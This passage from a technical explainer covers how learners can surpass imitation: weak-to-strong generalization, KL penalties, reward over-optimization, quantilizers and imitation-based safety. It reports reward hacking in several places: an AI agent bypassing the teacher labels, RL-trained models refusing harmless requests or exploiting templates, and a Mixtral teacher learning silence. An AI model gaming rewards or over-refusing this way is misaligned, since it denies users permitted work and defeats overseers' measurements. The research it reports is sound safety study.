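where all three are average squared differences. Suppose the correct answer to two questions is 5, and the teacher answers 4 and 8. A student that can only give the same answer to both questions minimises its disagreement with the teacher by answering 6. The teacher's error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, the disagreement is 4 and the student's error is 1. If the teacher had answered 7 both times, the student would have copied the mistake. The theorem assumes realizability and a convex class of functions, meaning one that includes every weighted average of its members. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop the convexity assumption and find that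 more confident student predictions can help, much as a lower temperature does.

A student can be more capable than its teacher and still learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a teacher that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that counts words can learn exactly this rule and do no better than the teacher. A student that starts from a good representation of sentence meaning has difficulty copying the rule's mistakes without also mislabelling similar reviews that the rule gets right.

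Two results from 2026 show other ways to keep a student from copying its teacher too closely. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a wide network trained on a narrower one's predictions. The student reproduces the teacher if training continues to the end, but stopping at the right time can reduce the student's error to roughly the square of the teacher's, though no lower. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of about 0.0001.

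Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) show in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can surpass its teacher even if it trains to the end and has no more capacity than the teacher. In some of their settings, this requires an intermediate number of teacher labels, because the student learns too little from too few labels and inherits the teacher's errors from too many. When independent demonstrators vote, by contrast, more data make the right answer clearer.

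How well these gains carry over to practice is uncertain. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine AI agents searched for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. A score of 0 meant that the strong model only matched the weak one, and a score of 1 meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. On judgements of chat responses, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was only half a percentage point. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, puts this within the range of noise.

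On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct. It ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer every time. The researchers disqualified this entry because it didn't use the teacher's labels.

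## Combining demonstrations with an imperfect known reward

The methods described so far for surpassing a demonstrator do not need a complete reward function, but designers often have one that is roughly right, such as the points in a game. The value-based prior combines such a reward with demonstrations. Syed and Schapire intended it only for imitating the demonstrator, but if the modelling MDP's rewards are close to the true ones, the estimated policy may earn more reward than the demonstrator does.

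### What a larger prior weight buys

Let L(π) be the log-likelihood of the record, and let π_α be a policy that exactly maximises L(π) + αV(π). Now take a larger prior weight, α′. Each policy is the best for its own weight, so

L(π_α) + αV(π_α) ≥ L(π_α′) + αV(π_α′), and

L(π_α′) + α′V(π_α′) ≥ L(π_α) + α′V(π_α).

Adding the two lines cancels the likelihoods and leaves

(α′ − α) · [V(π_α′) − V(π_α)] ≥ 0.

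The value in the modelling MDP therefore never falls as α rises, so every positive α does at least as well in the model as cloning (α = 0).

The true reward is another matter. Suppose the modelled reward is wrong by at most ε in any state. Syed and Schapire number the steps from 0 to H, so a run collects H + 1 rewards, and a policy's modelled value differs from its true value by at most (H + 1)ε. In the worst case, the model overrates the new policy and underrates the cloned one, which gives

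true gain over the clone ≥ modelled gain − 2(H + 1)ε.

The hopping robot collects two rewards per run, and the prior raises its modelled value from 1.5 to 2. The deduction is 4ε, so the robot is guaranteed to improve on the clone if ε is below 0.125. The bound is useless in Syed and Schapire's mazes, where a run collects 91 rewards and the model omits obstacles whose penalties average two-thirds of the goal's reward. The deduction there is therefore at least 121 times the reward for reaching the goal.

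The bound is loose because it allows for two policies that never visit the same states. Errors cancel in states both policies visit equally often, and an equal error in every state has no effect. Every policy also starts from the same distribution of states, so the first reward cancels and the deduction is actually at most 2Hε.

The reward bound holds for any two policies, but the result about α requires exact maximisers. Syed and Schapire's algorithm guarantees only stationary points, so in practice the modelled value could fall when the designer raises α. The designer could conclude from such a fall that at least one of the two runs missed the global maximum.

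A learner can also beat the clone without beating the demonstrator. The robot's extra 0.5 only brings it level with the demonstrator. A learner is guaranteed to surpass the demonstrator only if its modelled gain over the clone exceeds the deduction for reward errors plus the clone's shortfall relative to the demonstrator.

More demonstrations reduce that shortfall, but they also weaken the prior's influence, so a designer who wants a lasting improvement has to raise α in proportion to the number of demonstrations, n. In the earlier choice between A and B, a learner with α = n/2 keeps choosing B 36.6% of the time, while the demonstrator chooses it 25% of the time. If the true rewards are 1 for B and 0 for A, the learner earns about 46% more than the demonstrator. But α then sets how much imitation accuracy the designer will give up for reward, rather than expressing a belief that data can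 overrule.

### The imitator as the prior

Developers of language models usually combine the two sources the other way round. They first train a model to imitate text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward while penalising it for moving away from the imitative model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log[P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. It is zero when P and Q are the same and grows when P often produces outputs that are rare under Q. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The order matters. If P always chooses A and Q tosses a fair coin between A and B, then D_KL(P‖Q) is log 2, or 0.69, but D_KL(Q‖P) is infinite, because Q sometimes chooses an action that P never does.

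Let π_ref be the imitative policy, also called the reference or base policy, and r(x) the reward for output x. The learner maximises

E[r(x)] − β · D_KL(π‖π_ref),

where the average is over the learner's own outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, we can rewrite the objective as β log Z − β · D_KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

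The solution has the form of Bayes' rule, with the imitative model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Syed and Schapire instead use the reward to form the prior and the demonstrations as the evidence. They also define their distribution over policies and keep only the most probable one, whereas Korbak and colleagues define theirs over outputs, so their posterior is itself the policy.

Korbak and colleagues argue that a language model needs the penalty even if its reward is perfect, because without it the best policy is to produce the highest-scoring text every time. Researchers have seen milder forms of this collapse in translation, summarisation and code generation, where models lost fluency and variety. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing β.

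For a single choice, the two methods differ only in the direction of the divergence. Dividing Syed and Schapire's objective by α gives, apart from a constant,

V(π) − (n/α) · D_KL(clone‖π).

With four choices and α = 2, the matching penalty is β = n/α = 2. If the clone is the reference, A keeps its weight of 0.75 and B gets 0.25 × exp(1/2) = 0.412. After rescaling, B has a probability of 0.355, compared with 0.366 under the value-based prior.

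The results differ much more for C, the action that the demonstrator never chose. The table shows the probability that each method gives it.

| Reward for C | Value-based prior | KL penalty, reference gives C 0% | KL penalty, reference gives C 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.99 |

With the KL penalty, no reward can make the learner choose an action to which the reference gives zero probability. The value-based prior does not guarantee this. But neural networks seldom give any action zero probability, and a large reward can make the learner favor an action with a reference probability of only 1%. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference, their relative probability after training depends only on the difference in their rewards divided by β. If the reward function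 overrates one output by 5β, its probability relative to the other becomes about 148 times too high.

### Too much optimisation

The argument about α also applies to the KL penalty, so lowering β never reduces the expected value of the given reward. But the true reward may rise at first and then fall, which researchers call over-optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this with two reward models. A "gold" model stood in for the true reward, and the learner trained on an imperfect proxy for it. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed the formula

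d · (a − b log d), where d = √D_KL(π‖π_ref),

and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The gain is gone when log d = a/b, which means that d is e times its value at the peak and the divergence is about 7.4 times as large. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the true reward would peak at 20 nats and be back where it started at 148.

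In the same experiments, a KL penalty let the learner collect more proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve gold reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that stopping training at a chosen divergence already regularises the learner implicitly. How far the learner diverges therefore seems to matter more than whether an explicit penalty limits it.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also describes methods that train the policy directly on people's comparisons. Correcting for the known tendency to favour long answers did not remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses how much divergence to allow, which must depend on how many comparisons the designer used to fit the proxy.

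The protection a learner gets from staying close to the reference also depends on how large the rare errors are. The earlier bound assumed that no error exceeds ε. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the probability that the proxy overrates an output by more than t points is 1/t². A learner can raise this probability to 10/t, which adds at least about 10 points to its average proxy reward. Its divergence from the reference is only 0.08 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00015 nats at t = 1,000,000. The learner can therefore get arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference, and its outputs may be no better than before.

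If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality is light-tailed but has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that one model greatly overrated. Using the best of these 1% of the time would require a divergence of over 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about extreme errors, but Kwa and colleagues think errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. Their theorem shows only that bad policies exist within a small divergence, not that training would find them.

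### Quantilizers

Imitation offers some protection against serious harm because a learner that copies people accurately will not do things that people never do. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even very advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. Training on a reward can undo this protection by making rare actions common.

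Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an explicit limit on this effect. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises Taylor's method, called quantilization. A q-quantilizer works as follows:

1. Sort the possible actions by their expected value under the given reward.
2. Starting from the best, keep actions until they account for a fraction q of the imitative policy's probability.
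3. Choose among these actions at random, in the same proportions as the imitative policy.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, this gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost of the imitative policy.

If the imitative policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer causes one at most once in 100,000 decisions, even if the designer never thought of that kind of disaster. Suppose C has a reference probability of 1% and q is 0.5. The quantilizer chooses C 2% of the time, whether its reward is 3 or 20. With the KL penalty, the probability was 4% when the reward was 3 and 99% when it was 20.

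The limit applies to each decision separately, so it weakens quickly as the number of decisions grows. Twenty decisions at q = 0.5 could make some sequence of actions a million times more likely. Quantilizing whole plans would avoid this, but the learner would then have to search for plans good enough to qualify. MIRI also mentions that quantilizers can behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

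Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when quantilization is worth using. Carey divides the true reward into the given reward and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part lowers the demonstrations' true reward by at most k on average. If the hidden part is never positive, imitation guarantees an average true reward of at least its average given reward minus k, and a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of actions guarantees at least its own average given reward minus k/q. With k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, quantilization has the better guarantee only if the average given reward of the top tenth of actions exceeds that of imitation by more than 0.9.

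Under other assumptions, quantilization loses its advantage:

- If the hidden losses have a limit but the hidden benefits may not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimisation.
- If neither has a limit, only pure imitation guarantees anything.

Carey's analysis also shows a risk in the value-based prior. When hidden losses may be unlimited, a learner that gives any probability to an action absent from the demonstrations has no guarantee, because that action could carry all the hidden loss. The value-based prior can select such actions, so it is safe only if the designer's reward is accurate for them too.

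Carey compared quantilizers with imitation and pure optimisation on three games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a learner that maximised this reward fell over. Quantilizers did better on the true reward than pure optimisers in all three games. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game for which the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers were networks trained on the best recorded runs, so they only approximated the policies that the theory describes.

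### When the imitator is not the demonstrator

A quantilizer's limit and a KL penalty both measure distance from an imitative model, which is only an estimate of the demonstrator. Behaviour cloning makes D_KL(demonstrator‖clone) small, so the clone gives reasonable probability to whatever the demonstrator does, but it doesn't control the error in the other direction.

For matching the demonstrator's reward, this is the useful direction. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) analyses a learner that starts from a clone and then improves under a changing reward function, with a KL penalty on each update. Over T updates, the average shortfall on those rewards is at most

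D/(ηT) + ηH³/2,

where D is the divergence from the demonstrator to the clone, summed over the steps, and η is the size of the updates. With the best choice of η, this equals √(2DH³/T). In a ten-step task with 10,000 updates and D = 0.5, the bound is 0.32 points. If the learner instead started by choosing evenly among ten actions, D would be 23 for a deterministic demonstrator and the bound would be 2.1.

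Safety, by contrast, requires that the learner seldom do anything the demonstrator would not. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that closeness to an imitator does not ensure this. Suppose a demonstrator never takes some harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence from demonstrator to imitator is only 0.01 nats. A learner that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

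Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and gives more prior probability to those with shorter programs. For any program that imitates the demonstrator, there is another that behaves identically until some new kind of event occurs and then maximises reward. Because no data from before the event can distinguish the two, a switch that takes 20 extra bits of code leaves the second program with about a millionth of the first one's probability. If a learner switches to maximising reward after the event, its divergence from the imitator is at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues.

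More training data hardly improves the bound, because the data affects it only by determining which events are new, and simple new events become scarcer extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a language model, Mixtral. They trained it to play a teacher in conversations with a simulated student, and rewarded it according to how positive the student's replies were. The teacher could diverge from the original model by a fixed total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the reward function scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the teacher switched to silence, and staying silent afterwards added very little.

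A second language model compared transcripts and preferred the original model to the 20-nat version 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat version 84.7% of the time. A limit of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the original model shows once in 22,000 conversations, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. With the same total limit, longer conversations contained silence at least as often, so a small average divergence per token offers little protection.

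The experiment supports only part of the theory, namely that reward can redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would not produce. It doesn't show that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general, and the ideal imitator in the theorem is far from any existing model.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, and asks for help the rest of the time. Suppose three plausible models give a harmful action probabilities of 10%, 2% and 0%, and a safe action the rest. The imitator never takes the harmful action, takes the safe one 90% of the time, and asks for help the other 10%. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, a learner that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. Requests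 for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute the imitator for realistic tasks, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a simple ensemble of models when mistakes could be catastrophic.

One of several objections in a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong was that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something people cannot do themselves, which would require a more direct definition of good and bad. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they list reduced performance as a limitation and aim for systems that are "decently-superhuman".

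Other readers disagreed about whether rewards carry over to new situations better than behaviour does. One argued that if we can extend past rewards to a new situation, we can probably extend our idea of normal behaviour too. Another replied that we can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if some of the steps towards it look strange. The reply is convincing for goals whose results are easy to judge, but it does not address harmful side effects that the reward leaves out, which are the reason for staying close to human behaviour.

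### Recent results with language models and robots

Recent experiments confirm that an imperfect reward can make an imitative model worse. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models trained on demonstrations with the same models after reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, some models learned to refuse harmless requests, and others learned to follow a high-scoring template whatever the question. Answers that exploited the reward's flaws were even more common in cases where reinforcement learning had raised the reward than in the whole sample. Training on the reward had therefore created new failures.

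A KL penalty limits such damage, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that it also limits how much the model can learn. Its method instead steers training towards policies for which the reward is likely to be accurate. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) changes the reward itself to give uncertain outputs low scores. A KL penalty greatly improved the results with an ordinary reward model, but with the pessimistic one the trained model did better without a penalty, even though it moved far from its starting point. This suggests that moving far from the imitator is dangerous mainly because the reward is unreliable there.

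Some systems keep learning from demonstrations while also learning from reward. *SRFT* (2025) trains language models to reason using both signals in a single stage. It gives the demonstrations less weight when the model is very uncertain about what to write, because training an uncertain model to copy text unlike its own can reduce its performance.

In robotics, *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) addresses a related problem, that a robot may quickly unlearn what it copied once it begins to pursue a reward. The method reverses the formula of Korbak and colleagues. Instead of finding the best policy for a reward, it finds a reward for which the cloned policy is already the best:

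r = β · log(cloned probability / prior probability) + a constant.

The robot can then refine the clone with further experience, and the reward gives it no reason to abandon what it has learned. However, the derivation assumes that the clone is optimal. In the choice between A and B, with an even prior and β = 2, this reward would score A 2.2 points above B only because the demonstrator chose A three times as often. If B is better, pursuing the reward would strengthen the demonstrator's mistake.
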